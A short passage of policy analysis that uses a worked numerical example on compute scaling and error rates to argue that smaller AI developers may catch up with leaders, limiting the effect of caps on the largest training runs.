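Predictable growth could make some tools less useful. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that additional compute may bring diminishing returns, so developers with modest resources could eventually approach the leaders' capabilities. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute always halves a model's error rate. A leader with 100 times as much compute as a smaller rival might make errors on 2% of tasks, compared with the rival's 8%. If both increased their compute a hundredfold, the rates would fall to 0.5% and 2%. The leader would still have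 100 times as much compute, but its advantage would have shrunk from 6 percentage points to 1.5.

The advantage would last longer on long tasks. If an attack had 32 steps that all had to succeed, each with the error rate above, the gap in success rates would shrink only from about 45 percentage points to 33. But the smaller rival's chance of completing the attack would rise from 7% to 52%. Even if a regulator had predicted this rise exactly, limiting the largest training runs would do little to prevent it.
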